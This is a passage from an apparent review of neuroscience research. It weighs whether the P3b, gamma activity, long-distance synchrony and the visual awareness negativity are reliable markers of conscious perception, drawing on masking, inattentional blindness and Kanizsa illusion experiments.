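If the effect is real, the volunteers' brains must have distinguished two words that nobody saw and kept some record of how often each had appeared, because a word is rare only in relation to the rest of the sequence. This would conflict with the common view that unconscious processing is simple and brief.

The evidence that volunteers were unaware is better than in many similar experiments. Both their reports and their test scores indicated that they saw nothing. Detection is a demanding standard because people can often tell that something appeared without being able to read it. The standard comes from a long programme of research by two of the four researchers, Howard Shevrin and Michael Snodgrass. *Subliminal unconscious conflict alpha power inhibits supraliminal conscious symptom experience* explains that they define the objective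 detection threshold as the point at which d′ does not differ from zero. As in other such experiments, the volunteers may have been tired or the test too short.

In 2001, members of the same group reported a precursor to the 2015 result. The experiment used the same two words, again in a ratio of 80 to 20, but with no mask. Each word appeared for just 1 millisecond. The rare word evoked a larger positive wave than the frequent one across the same three electrodes. Over a broad window of 200 to 900 milliseconds, the effect size (eta squared) was 0.18, meaning that rarity accounted for about 18% of the variation in amplitude once differences between people were removed. Over a narrower window of 400 to 760 milliseconds, it was 0.27. The tests were one-tailed, but both effects would also have been significant at the usual 5% level in a two-tailed test.

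In that earlier experiment, people with a higher d′ showed a smaller difference between rare and frequent words. If a few partly seen words had caused the effect, it should have been largest in the people who detected the most. This counts against residual awareness as the explanation, but not decisively, because when everyone's true d′ is close to zero, much of the variation in scores is measurement error.

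### The objections

Naccache and colleagues criticised the 2015 experiment on several grounds. They objected that it used three electrodes in a line, which reveal little of the scalp distribution that distinguishes a P3b from a P3a. They also noted that an oddball normally evokes a negative wave, the mismatch negativity, before the P3. Silverstein's recordings lacked this wave, and the small difference at that time was in the opposite direction.

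This objection concerns the identity of the wave, not whether the brain distinguished rare words from frequent ones. The wave was probably a P3b, since its parietal maximum and the principal component analysis both favour that interpretation. But with three midline electrodes, the analysis could use little besides timing and the front-to-back gradient.

Naccache and colleagues' criticism of the statistics is more serious. They noted that Silverstein's team tested for differences only in time windows chosen in advance, and said the effects looked little larger than the fluctuations before the word appeared or at other times in the recording. They recommended testing every time point and then looking for clusters of significant differences. Choosing windows in advance prevents researchers from searching for the largest gap and reporting only that, but it doesn't test whether the difference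 was specific to the moment when a P3b should occur. If the averages drifted just as much before the word, the effect might be noise.

The experiment also included no visible words, so the team could not compare the size, timing, duration and scalp distribution of the responses to seen and unseen words. This comparison matters because, on the workspace account, a masked word might produce only a small, brief wave, whereas conscious perception produces a large, sustained P3b. The team did not look for other signals that the theory associates with conscious access, such as a late increase in gamma activity.

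Naccache and colleagues added that the result had to be weighed against many studies that found unconscious processing without a P3b, including studies of blindsight and of visual neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space after brain damage. This is a reasonable demand on a surprising finding, but it would be stronger if the researchers in those studies had asked people to attend to hidden stimuli and had varied how rare the stimuli were, because a P3b depends on both attention and rarity.

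In their last objection, they accept that the wave is a P3b but attribute it to consciousness of some after-effect of the hidden word, not of the word itself. An unseen LEFT might slightly activate the motor areas, for instance, and an attentive person might notice faint surprise when the rare word came up. They cited in support an experiment by Kobe Desender and colleagues in which a masked shape either agreed or conflicted with a visible one. Volunteers could tell to some degree how difficult a trial had been, and their judgements correlated with the late P3 but not with an earlier wave that the conflict also affected.

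The volunteers' failure on the detection test doesn't rule this out, because they reported only whether a word was present, not whether a trial felt unusual. Experimenters could check the explanation by asking about that feeling on each trial, or by using words unrelated to movement. Without such a check, it is hard to refute, since a defender could attribute any P3b evoked by an unseen stimulus to an unreported feeling.

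Silverstein, Snodgrass and colleagues (2016), in *Unconscious P3b and complex unconscious processing*, replied to the commentary and stood by their claim. The criticisms weaken the claim but do not refute it. Two experiments that hid the words in different ways found that rare words evoked a larger late positive wave, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for the 2015 recordings alone. However, both experiments came from one group, and neither shows how the wave compares with the P3b to a visible word.

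### Unseen colours and other cases

*Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* (Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard, 2014) reports a masking experiment that makes that comparison, though its main purpose was different. Volunteers watched a field of 400 short white lines that kept changing direction. On some trials, some of the lines formed a square, and on others, four of them turned red. These patterns lasted either 300 milliseconds, long enough for almost everyone to see them, or about 16 milliseconds before the next random pattern masked them.

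Volunteers looked for a colour pattern (three red lines) in some blocks, which made colour relevant to the task, and for a diamond in others, which made shape relevant. The researchers left out all trials with a target or a button press, and measured the response to the square and to the four red lines. They subtracted the response to a random pattern of the same duration from each of these. The experiment used 96 electrodes, compared with three in Michigan.

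| | P3b to four red lines | P3b to a square |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, relevant to the task | 8.28 microvolts | 7.72 microvolts |
| Seen, irrelevant | 1.73 microvolts | not significant |
| Unseen, relevant | 1.31 microvolts | not significant |
| Unseen, irrelevant | not significant | not significant |

Unseen red lines evoked a P3b when volunteers were looking for red lines. This P3b was about a sixth the size of the one evoked by red lines that volunteers saw and needed for the task, and it came slightly earlier than the one evoked by red lines they saw but did not need. Unseen squares did not evoke a P3b.

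After the recording, the researchers tested awareness by having volunteers press a button whenever they noticed colour or shape, with 30 trials for each kind of stimulus. They excluded five of the 26 volunteers for noticing at least one brief colour pattern and three others for poor recordings. Selecting people in this way can leave some who are partly aware. In a separate group of 11, six noticed the brief colours on 10% to 40% of trials.

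A few seen trials probably can't account for the whole effect. If a seen trial evoked 8.28 microvolts and an unseen one nothing, volunteers would have had to see about 16% of the brief colours to produce the average of 1.31 microvolts. Someone who sees 16% of them has only about a 0.5% chance of noticing none in 30 trials, yet all 18 remaining volunteers noticed none. This calculation assumes that volunteers were as attentive in the test as in the recording, and that they pressed the button for every glimpse. The second assumption is doubtful because nobody pressed it for a random pattern, which suggests that they answered cautiously even though the instructions encouraged them to respond to any glimpse.

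These results make it hard to defend the P3b as a marker by counting it only when it is large and sustained. The threshold would have to fall between 1.31 microvolts, the P3b for unseen colours, and 1.73, the P3b for colours that people saw but didn't need, which leaves little room. Defenders could set a much higher threshold and treat only a strong P3b as a sign of conscious access, but they would then miss much of what people see.

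In 2020, Teresa Schubert, Michael McCloskey and colleagues described RFS, a patient with a degenerative brain disease who saw most digits as a meaningless tangle of lines. RFS also could not see faces or words that were part of these digits. Yet the brain's responses to them, including a P3b to target words, were indistinguishable from its responses to faces and words that RFS did see, so the size of the P3b did not reveal whether RFS had seen a word. Dembski and colleagues list this among the preliminary signs that a P3b can occur without consciousness. The evidence comes from a single patient with a diseased brain, and it depends on what the patient reported.

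Unseen stimuli can also alter the P3b to visible ones. In an experiment published in 1997, visible stimuli made up 24% of a sequence and the rest were too faint to detect. The visible stimuli evoked a larger P3b than when they appeared at the same times without the faint ones between them. The faint stimuli seem to have made the visible ones count as rare, which would mean that the process behind the P3b is affected by events people are not aware of. This is a weaker finding than a P3b to an unseen stimulus, because the wave still followed something people saw.

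Other experiments found no P3 without awareness. In *Robust Single Trial Identification of Conscious Percepts Triggered by Sensory Events* (2014), volunteers watched for small changes in a visual stimulus. The average response to the smallest change differed from the response to the unchanged stimulus only in the version of the task in which people became aware of the change. *Breaching Subjects' Thoughts Privacy* (2021) describes a test of whether an attacker could use a P300 to learn which images a person recognises. Ten people saw target images for 10 to 500 milliseconds, and subliminal images produced no detectable effect. This null result is weak evidence, because the researchers searched for the wave by eye and found it only slightly more than half the time even with images that people could see.

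None of these studies directly repeated the Michigan experiment, and opinion about it has changed little. Schlossmacher et al. (2020) write that the P3 to deviant stimuli seems to require conscious processing, and cite Silverstein's work as the exception. Dembski et al. (2021) write that the validity and replicability of such findings were still disputed. Evidence from sleepers and patients with brain injuries is a separate matter, because their overall state of consciousness is in question as well as their awareness of the stimulus.

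### Seen stimuli without a P3b

The evidence that people can see something without producing a P3b is much stronger. In the oddball task, for example, only the rare stimuli evoke the wave, but as Dembski and colleagues point out, volunteers presumably see or hear the frequent ones too. A correlate of conscious perception should accompany everything a person perceives.

Experiments with inattentional blindness led to the same conclusion with stimuli that people had at first missed. In *Neural Signatures of Conscious Face Perception in an Inattentional Blindness Paradigm* (2015), Shafto and Pitts used the three-phase inattentional blindness design and showed volunteers line drawings of faces behind rings of moving green dots. In the first phase, volunteers watched for a dot that brightened, and afterward 15 of the 30 gave no sign of having noticed the faces. After the second phase, all 30 were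 very confident that they had seen the faces, yet the faces had still evoked no P3b. The wave appeared only in the third phase, when volunteers had to look for faces with a missing feature. Pitts and colleagues had already found the same with simple shapes.

In *Distinguishing the neural correlates of perceptual awareness and post-perceptual processing*, Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers pictures of animals and objects that were visible or invisible depending on how close in time the masks were to the pictures. Volunteers reported what they saw on only half of the trials. Visible pictures evoked a robust P3b when volunteers reported them and none when they didn't.

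A defender of the P3b can object that people who have nothing to report pay less attention and so see less clearly. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh tested this in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* (2022). Volunteers first counted green rings while striped patches appeared, and were then unexpectedly asked to adjust the contrast of a patch to match the ones they had seen. The true contrast was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, volunteers set it to 0.33 after this no-report phase and to 0.57 after a phase in which they had reported the patches.

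The objection was therefore partly right, although memory for unimportant patches may fade faster than memory for important ones. In a second experiment, with EEG, the researchers lowered the real contrast of the patches from 0.6 to 0.3 while volunteers continued to report them. The P3b stayed about the same, so a loss of clarity this large doesn't explain why the wave disappears without a report. But a patch with a contrast of 0.3 is still easy to see, so the experiment didn't test barely visible stimuli.

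Giorgi, Bonomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity*, used touch to separate reporting from relevance. They gave 30 volunteers brief electrical pulses at the right wrist, some just strong enough to feel and others strong enough to make the thumb twitch. Volunteers received the pulses passively, counted them, or did a counting task in which only flashes of light mattered. Pulses that volunteers counted evoked a larger positive wave over the centre of the head, with the timing and position of a P3b, than pulses in either of the other conditions. There was no such difference between the other two conditions, even when the pulses were strong and unmistakable.

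These results weaken the reason for expecting a P3b to be sufficient for awareness, but they do not refute the claim, and Dembski and colleagues leave the possibility open. The P3b closely follows relevance to the task, and the clearest signs of an unconscious P3b come from volunteers who were searching for the stimuli they failed to see: hidden words in Michigan, and red lines in the experiment by Pitts and colleagues. If the brain can treat a stimulus as relevant before the person is aware of it, an unseen stimulus should produce a small P3b.

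Workspace theorists can argue that stimuli outside the task never gain full conscious access. On this view, volunteers who ignored the faces were at most fleetingly aware of them, so the P3b should have been absent. But those volunteers could say afterwards, with great confidence, that they had seen faces, and Dehaene and Changeux define conscious processing by what people can report. To keep the P3b as a marker of access, its defenders would have to say that access requires using information at the time, not just being able to report it if asked.

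## Gamma activity and synchrony between brain areas

Researchers find the P3b by averaging the voltage over many trials. This hides most fast rhythms, because a wave that peaks on one trial may be in a trough at the same moment on the next. To study gamma activity, which runs at roughly 30 to 100 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), they usually measure its strength on each trial and then average the results. They call this average induced gamma.

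### Power and synchrony

Gamma power is the strength of the gamma rhythm at one electrode. It rises when many nearby neurons fluctuate together, because their small voltages add up. Electrodes on or in the brain also pick up "high gamma", a broad rise in power that extends well above 50 Hz without one dominant rhythm. According to Stockart and colleagues, many researchers take high gamma as a sign of how fast the neurons near the electrode are firing.

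Synchrony compares two electrodes. Two areas can both produce strong gamma activity while their rhythms drift past each other, and two weak rhythms can keep perfect step. The usual measure is the phase-locking value (PLV):

PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|

Here N is the number of trials, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases at the two electrodes, meaning how far each wave has advanced through its cycle at a given moment. The term exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂)) is an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase difference. The formula averages the arrows over all trials and takes the length of the average arrow. Four trials are enough to show how it behaves:

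| Phase differences on the four trials | Average arrow (x, y) | PLV |
|---|---|---|
| 30°, 30°, 30°, 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | 1 |
| 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | (0, 0) | 0 |

The phase-locking value (PLV) between two rhythms is 1 when the lag between them is the same on every trial, even if they don't peak together. When the phases are random, the PLV is seldom exactly zero. With 80 trials it averages about 0.1, so experimenters compare the measured PLV with a baseline or a control condition.

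### Why gamma became a candidate

When a red ball rolls left past a green one, different groups of neurons respond to colour and to movement, and the brain must keep "red" together with "leftward". Crick and Koch proposed that synchronised firing does this. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* calls their proposal the "40 Hz hypothesis" and credits it with helping to revive the scientific study of consciousness.

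The early evidence came from cats, in which neurons 7 millimetres apart in the visual cortex fired in step at gamma frequencies when a moving bar stimulated both. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* also describes an experiment on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception alternates between them. Gamma synchrony indicated which image the cat was perceiving.

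But Gaillard and colleagues point out that some of the first recordings of gamma synchrony came from anaesthetised cats. If those cats were unconscious, there was evidence that gamma synchrony within the visual cortex is not a sufficient marker of consciousness before anyone proposed that it was.

### Gamma activity without awareness

The most detailed human evidence comes from Gaillard and colleagues' study of ten epilepsy patients. The patients saw words for 29 milliseconds, with or without a mask afterwards, and judged whether each word was threatening. Their d′ for masked words averaged 0.02, and none did better than chance.

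Masked words raised gamma power (50 to 100 Hz). From 100 to 200 milliseconds after the word, this response did not differ significantly from the response to visible words. It was much weaker between 200 and 300 milliseconds, and after 300 milliseconds only visible words had any effect. Masked words raised gamma power in the occipital and temporal lobes, while visible words raised it in all four lobes.

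The patients were tested on the meaning of the words, but the gamma response differed between words and blanks, so a patient could have glimpsed a few letters and still failed the test. That probably happened rarely, since volunteers in the similar 2001 experiment detected fewer than 1% of masked words.

Luo, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Visual Awareness, Emotion, and Gamma Band Synchronization*, found that emotional stimuli evoked more gamma activity than neutral ones in the amygdala and in visual, prefrontal, parietal and posterior cingulate cortex, whether or not people could become aware of the stimuli. They concluded that gamma is "related to, but not sufficient for, consciousness". Their measure, event-related synchronisation, is an increase in power within an area. Despite its name, it doesn't show whether distant areas were synchronised.

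Stockart and colleagues describe a similar result for hearing, in recordings from 31 patients who listened for sounds near the threshold of hearing. Sounds the patients missed still raised high gamma power, mostly in the auditory cortex, while sounds they heard raised it in frontal, insular and occipital areas as well.

Gamma synchrony can also persist, or even increase, in early non-REM sleep, under anaesthesia and during epileptic seizures. These cases are evidence against gamma as a marker of whether a person is conscious, and deep anaesthesia is the clearest of the three. People woken from non-REM sleep report having had an experience more than a third of the time, so gamma during sleep may sometimes accompany a dream. Some seizures also leave a person partly conscious.

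Gamma may not be necessary for seeing either. In 2015, Dora Hermes and colleagues recorded from the surface of the human visual cortex and found strong narrowband gamma rhythms when people looked at striped patterns, but not when they looked at natural images or visual noise, which they could also see clearly. This finding applies to narrowband rhythms, not to the broadband high gamma that most intracranial studies measure.

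### Visibility or sensory evidence

Gamma power is often higher on seen trials than on unseen ones, but this may be only because a stronger signal from the eyes both raises gamma power and makes people more likely to see. Aru, Axmacher and colleagues (2012), in *Local Category-Specific Gamma Band Responses in the Visual Cortex*, tested this by making pictures easier to see in two ways. Six epilepsy patients viewed noisy photographs for 150 milliseconds and reported whether they had seen a person. Some photographs contained less noise than others, and the patients had studied clear versions of half of them beforehand. Less noise and previous exposure increased "seen" reports by similar amounts.

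At seven electrodes, gamma power (70 to 150 Hz) was higher for photographs with a person than for those without. At five of these, it was also higher when patients reported seeing the person. Less noise raised gamma power at six of the seven electrodes, but previous exposure did not raise it at any of them. Aru and colleagues concluded that gamma activity in these areas reflects the processing of sensory evidence, not conscious perception.

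The lack of a detectable exposure effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test could have missed a marker that perfectly followed seeing. Aru and colleagues calculated that their test had about a 90% chance of detecting a 30% change in gamma power, but such a marker might have changed much less. Suppose seen pictures evoke 50% more gamma than unseen ones, and exposure raises the share of seen pictures from 40% to 60%. Average gamma power would then rise from 1.2 to 1.3 times the unseen level, an increase of about 8%. The effect of noise is stronger evidence. It was easy to detect even though it came with a similar gain in visibility, so gamma must have been following something besides visibility.

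Stockart and colleagues raise another possibility, that previous exposure changed what patients reported rather than what they experienced. A patient who recognises the background of a photograph may be more willing to say that a person was there. The patients seldom said "seen" when no person was present (an average of 1.5 times in 44 trials), but those catch photographs were all new, so they can't be used to test whether familiarity loosened the criterion for reporting a person. Aru and colleagues replicated the gain in visibility with an 11-point scale in eight other volunteers, but a looser criterion would also raise ratings on that scale.

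Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, reached the same conclusion without using exposure. Twenty-five people looked for faces in scrambled images while sensors outside the head measured the brain's magnetic fields. When the faces were at the threshold of detection, gamma power in the ventral visual cortex did not differ significantly between trials on which people saw a face and those on which they did not. This null result has limited weight because Aru and colleagues found such a difference using electrodes on the brain, which are more sensitive.

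Other experiments suggest that gamma depends on what people do with a stimulus. Pitts et al. (2014) used the three-phase inattentional blindness design to study gamma as well as the P3. According to the summary by Havlík, Kozáková and Horáček (2017) in *Why and How. The Future of the Central Questions of Consciousness*, gamma was robust when the shapes were relevant to the task and absent when they were not.

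Attention also raises gamma power, so it may have confounded the link between gamma and awareness. In 2008, Valentin Wyart and Catherine Tallon-Baudry tried to separate the effects of attention and awareness. Volunteers attended towards or away from faint stimuli that they saw about half the time. Seen stimuli evoked more mid-frequency gamma activity than unseen ones regardless of attention, and attention increased higher-frequency gamma activity whether or not people saw the stimulus. The review *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* also places awareness-related gamma before attention-related gamma, which appears at about 350 milliseconds.

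The marker could therefore be restricted to mid-frequency gamma. Some reports of gamma without awareness, such as the report of gamma responses to masked words, may then reflect the patients' effort to see. But Wyart and Tallon-Baudry sorted identical stimuli by the volunteers' answers, and this design can't rule out that mid-frequency gamma is a prerequisite for awareness, a random surge of visual activity that makes a faint stimulus easier to see.

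Gamma can increase even when something disappears from view. In *Intracranial spectral amplitude dynamics of perceptual suppression*, lowering the contrast of a ring made it invisible because patients had adapted to the higher contrast, and broadband gamma in the lateral occipital and temporal cortex rose at the same time. Stockart and colleagues suggest that the rise signalled a noteworthy event, since the patients' task was to report when the ring vanished at the end of the trial.

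Other recordings support a link between gamma activity and visibility, at least for faces. In a five-patient study that Stockart and colleagues review, high gamma in the fusiform gyrus matched ratings on the Perceptual Awareness Scale better than it matched the physical strength of a suppressed face. Stockart's group trained a classifier to tell seen from unseen faces using high gamma activity in 29 patients. They then applied it to recordings in which the patients gave no report and the faces appeared at two intensities. The classifier could distinguish the two intensities using activity in the ventral visual cortex, but not in parietal or frontal cortex.

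That result makes it unlikely that gamma in the ventral visual cortex is merely a by-product of reporting. It doesn't answer Aru and colleagues' objection, because a stronger face also supplies more sensory evidence. If patients were more likely to see the stronger faces, the classifier may have learned to detect intensity.

### Synchrony between distant areas

Defenders of the marker can accept all of this and argue that local gamma was the wrong signal, because consciousness requires synchrony between distant areas, whereas unconscious processing involves synchrony within an area. Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007), in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*, tested this with scalp EEG. Fifteen volunteers saw a word for 33 milliseconds between two masks and compared it with another word half a second later. Dim masks left the first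 word visible, and bright masks made it invisible. Volunteers were right 94.5% of the time with visible words and 52.2% of the time with invisible ones, not significantly better than guessing.

Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, gamma power at 50 to 57 Hz was about the same for visible and invisible words. The average phase-locking value (PLV) over all pairs of electrodes was higher for visible words, with phase locking between occipital, parietal and frontal sites. The brain also processed the invisible words, since in a separate experiment with the same masks they sped up responses to related words by 15 milliseconds.

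Scalp recordings can show false synchrony when activity from one source reaches two electrodes at once. Melloni and colleagues argued that this did not explain their result, because false synchrony has no lag and fades with distance, whereas the lags in their data did not centre on zero and distant electrodes were synchronised more often than near ones. The statistics are a greater concern. The difference between conditions was only just significant (p = 0.044), and the team tested it at the same times and frequencies they had selected because the conditions differed there. This makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

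Gaillard and colleagues also found long-distance synchrony only for visible words, but in the beta range (13 to 30 Hz) rather than the gamma range. Across 1,283 pairs of electrodes, visible words increased beta synchrony between 300 and 500 milliseconds, and masked words had no significant effect. Beta power fell as beta synchrony rose, and high gamma power rose without any detectable increase in gamma synchrony.

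| | Melloni and colleagues | Gaillard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Scalp EEG, 15 volunteers | Electrodes in the brain, 10 patients |
| Gamma power for unseen words | Similar to seen words | Similar until 200 milliseconds, then weaker |
| Long-distance synchrony found only for seen words | 50–57 Hz | 13–30 Hz |
| Time after the word | 80–130 milliseconds | 300–500 milliseconds |

Distant areas may synchronize better in beta than in gamma because signals take roughly 5 to 15 milliseconds to cross large distances in the cortex. A delay of 10 milliseconds is a fifth of a cycle at 20 Hz but four fifths at 80 Hz, so a small variation in the delay disrupts the faster rhythm much more. This account fits the intracranial data but makes the early gamma synchrony on the scalp harder to explain. Melloni and colleagues suggested that they had detected an early event that decision-making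 had obscured in other studies.

Gaillard and colleagues did not predict the frequency of the synchrony they found. Earlier computer simulations of the workspace had pointed to gamma, at around 40 Hz, and they described their study of rhythms as exploratory. Dehaene and Changeux later listed long-distance synchrony at both beta and gamma frequencies as a measure of conscious access. This measure fits both experiments, but a marker that can appear in either band, at any time from 80 to 500 milliseconds, is difficult to refute.

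The statistical tests on the intracranial data treated electrode pairs as independent, although many pairs shared an electrode and all came from ten people, so the very small p-values exaggerate the certainty of the results. Few patients had both frontal and posterior electrodes, so synchrony between those areas, the link most important to workspace theory, was almost untested. Pairs with one electrode in each hemisphere did show more beta synchrony for visible words and less for masked ones.

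Masked words also produced some signs of communication between recording sites. Beta synchrony rose briefly among electrodes within the posterior visual areas, though the test was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gaillard and colleagues also used Granger causality, which measures how well past activity at one site helps to predict activity at another. Only visible words increased these influences between distant sites after 300 milliseconds. Between 200 and 300 milliseconds, however, masked words shifted the balance towards influence from the front of the brain to the back. The researchers had not expected this, and attributed it to the patients' effort to identify the words. Front-to-back influence can therefore occur without awareness, so only the size, timing or direction of influence could distinguish visible words from masked ones.

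Other experiments also link synchrony to visibility. In *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning* (2012), visible and invisible faces evoked such similar patterns in the ventral visual cortex that a classifier trained on one kind could detect the other. Only visible faces changed synchrony and increased the connectivity between higher and lower visual areas. *Binding binding* cites a study of binocular rivalry in which brief bursts of gamma synchrony across the brain accompanied visibility. The bursts began to peak 250 to 400 milliseconds before people reported a change in what they saw. Rivalry is useful here because the images stay the same while perception changes.

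The synchrony in these studies could still reflect reporting a stimulus rather than being aware of it. Stockart and colleagues note in their 2026 review that the intracranial studies of connectivity in vision, including the one by Gaillard and colleagues, required a report in every condition. Judging a word and preparing an answer probably require distant areas to interact, and Gaillard's patients could judge only the words they had read. It is also still unclear whether previous exposure, which left local gamma unchanged, would increase long-distance synchrony. Aru and colleagues could not test this because their electrodes covered too little of the brain.

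An experiment published in 2025 showed 256 people clearly visible pictures for different lengths of time. Proponents of workspace theory and integrated information theory had agreed on their predictions beforehand. The researchers found synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were seeing. They did not find the synchrony within the posterior cortex that integrated information theory had predicted would last as long as a picture stayed in view. Because everyone saw the pictures, the experiment tested whether synchrony accompanies perception, but not whether synchrony disappears without perception.

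Synchrony between distant areas has also failed as a marker of conscious state. Long-distance coherence, a related measure, can increase under the anaesthetic propofol and during generalised seizures, when large parts of the brain fall into the same slow or repetitive rhythm. Early papers by workspace theorists treated long-distance synchrony as necessary for conscious access but not sufficient, so synchrony without consciousness does not refute their theory. However, a doctor cannot conclude from synchrony alone that a patient is conscious.

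## Early sensory responses and feedback within the visual cortex

Lamme holds that exchanges between neighbouring visual areas can produce an experience even if nothing reaches the frontal cortex, whereas workspace theorists look for consciousness in exchanges between distant parts of the brain. Lamme's marker should therefore appear earlier than the P3b and nearer the back of the head.

### The first sweep and the feedback after it

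Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1). Railo, Koivisto and Revonsuo (2011), in *Tracking the processes behind conscious perception*, put the first V1 activity at 40 to 70 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. From V1 the signals travel up through a series of areas. Areas along the ventral stream, on the underside of the brain, respond to increasingly complex things, and the last ones respond to objects and faces. This feedforward sweep is fast, and the visual system can analyse a whole scene in under 150 milliseconds.

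Higher areas also send feedback signals to lower ones, and neurons within one area influence each other through lateral connections. Both are called recurrent processing. Feedback lets a V1 neuron that registers only a short piece of line respond differently when that piece belongs to a square.

In Lamme's model, phenomenal consciousness arises only when higher and lower areas of the ventral stream exchange signals. If the exchange spreads to frontal and parietal cortex, the person can also reflect on the experience and report it. Block's two kinds of consciousness, phenomenal and access, thus have separate mechanisms in the model.

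The main argument for the model is that the sweep can do a lot without awareness. *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning* showed that the ventral visual cortex distinguishes faces from other things even when people cannot see them. Awareness must therefore require more than recognising a category. Activity after the sweep corresponds more closely to what people perceive. Magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt early visual areas also interfere with vision at two separate times, once before higher areas contribute and once after.

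Stephen Macknik and Susana Martinez-Conde have argued that bursts of feedforward activity produce conscious perception and that feedback only modulates it. People with damage to V1 can have faint visual experiences, so feedback to V1 may not be necessary for conscious vision. Lamme's theory could still be correct if feedback among the remaining visual areas is enough.

Early sensory responses are poor markers of consciousness. The P1, a positive wave about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus, was larger for seen than unseen stimuli in several experiments. Railo and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which enlarges the P1. In one of those experiments, unseen stimuli evoked no P1, which suggests that people had not attended to them. A later experiment did not replicate the result. The P1 may also include some of the earliest feedback, so its timing alone cannot distinguish the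 initial feedforward sweep from later feedback.

### The visual awareness negativity

The scalp signal that best fits Lamme's theory is the visual awareness negativity (VAN). To measure it, researchers subtract the event-related potential for unseen stimuli from the one for seen stimuli. The result is usually a negative voltage around 200 to 250 milliseconds over the occipital and temporal cortex, although some experiments place it closer to 300.

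Eklund and Wiens (2018), in *Visual awareness negativity is an early neural correlate of awareness*, registered their plan before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. Volunteers tried to locate a faint striped patch in one of four quadrants. Among trials with correct answers, the researchers compared those on which volunteers reported seeing the patch with those on which they did not. The researchers found very strong evidence for a visual awareness negativity (VAN) with both large and small patches.

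The VAN also varies with experience when the picture stays the same. People who hear two beeps during a single flash sometimes see a second, illusory flash. *Neural correlates of consciousness in the sound-induced flash illusion* analysed 33 people and found that trials with two beeps and one flash evoked a VAN at about 250 to 305 milliseconds when people reported the extra flash, compared with trials when they did not. *Electrophysiological correlates of sustained conscious perception* notes that the VAN, unlike the P3b, remains when people see a stimulus irrelevant to their task.

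*The P3 Reflects Awareness and Can Be Modulated by Confidence* reports a visual awareness negativity (VAN) but also discusses two earlier experiments that did not find one, possibly because the stimuli were small or masked, or because the analysis averaged electrodes on both sides of the head when the stimulus appeared on only one side.

The VAN is usually calculated by subtracting the response to unseen stimuli from the response to seen stimuli, so by definition it cannot occur without awareness. Suppose the average voltage is −1 microvolt on blank trials, −2 on unseen trials and −4 on seen trials. The VAN is then −2 microvolts, and it excludes the extra −1 microvolt that the unseen stimulus evoked. To detect that response, experimenters must compare unseen stimuli with blanks or control images.

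Pitts, Martinez and Hillyard (2012) showed people grids of short lines that either formed a shape or pointed in random directions. During inattentional blindness, shapes evoked more negative voltages than random grids from about 160 to 220 milliseconds. A later negativity, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds, matched the VAN in timing and position and appeared only once people had noticed the shapes. In the 2014 masking experiment with squares and red lines, Pitts and colleagues again found no such negativity for unseen patterns, whether or not volunteers were looking for them.

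There is little evidence that the VAN occurs without awareness, and the existing results suggest that it does not. But these are null results from scalp EEG, which can miss small signals, and there is reason to expect a small VAN on unseen trials. In *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception*, the VAN grew with each step of the Perceptual Awareness Scale. A signal that varies by degrees should be slightly stronger on some trials that people call unseen, because of where they set their response criterion.

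The earlier negativity, at 160 to 220 milliseconds, is a better candidate for a signal that occurs without awareness. Pitts and colleagues call it preconscious and think it reflects the joining of line segments into contours. If that joining depends on recurrent processing, then some recurrent processing occurs without awareness. Researchers cannot identify the connections involved from scalp recordings, so they have turned to an illusion that seems to require feedback.

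### The Kanizsa triangle

A Kanizsa triangle consists of three black discs at the corners of an imaginary triangle, each with a wedge cut out, like Pac-Men facing inwards. Most people see a triangle lying on top of the discs, with edges that continue across the gaps and a surface brighter than the background. Turning the discs outwards makes the triangle disappear, although the amount of ink stays the same. Johannes Fahrenfort explained to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that people actually see the surface rather than deduce it.

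No single disc contains the triangle, so the brain must combine information from all three. *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context* (Banica and Schwarzkopf, 2016) describes an experiment that used magnetic pulses to trace the order of events. Disrupting the lateral occipital cortex, a higher area that responds to objects, removed the illusion only when the pulse came early. Disrupting V1 and its neighbour V2 removed it only when the pulse came later. This order would be expected if the higher area works out the surface and sends the result back. Brain imaging also fits this account, since real stimuli activate all the layers of V1 while illusory figures activate mainly the deep layers, where feedback signals arrive.

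A signal that distinguishes a Kanizsa figure from its control is therefore a plausible sign of feedback, but not necessarily of consciousness. Someone who sees three Pac-Men and no triangle is just as conscious as someone who sees the triangle. Feedback could be necessary for perceiving the illusory triangle without being what makes perception conscious.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Vandenbroucke, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2014) made an early attempt to separate the Kanizsa illusion from reports of it. Using fMRI, they found a pattern of activity specific to the Kanizsa figure both in people who reported it and in people who did not. A classifier trained on the unreported figures could recognise the reported ones. But they questioned people after the scan, so some may have seen the figure and forgotten it.

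### The illusion during the attentional blink

Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Perceptual integration without conscious access* (2016; final version 2017) by asking people on every trial what they had seen. Eleven volunteers watched a rapid stream of red figures containing two black ones, each shown for 10 milliseconds. Each black figure either produced an illusory surface or was a control, and at the end of the trial the volunteers said which of the two had contained a surface. The second black figure came 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first, when the attentional blink is strong, or 600 to 900 milliseconds after. On half the trials, strong masks followed the second figure.

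The experimenters measured performance as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Volunteers scored 0.90 on the first figure. The blink and the masks both lowered the score on the second figure, and the masks lowered it more.

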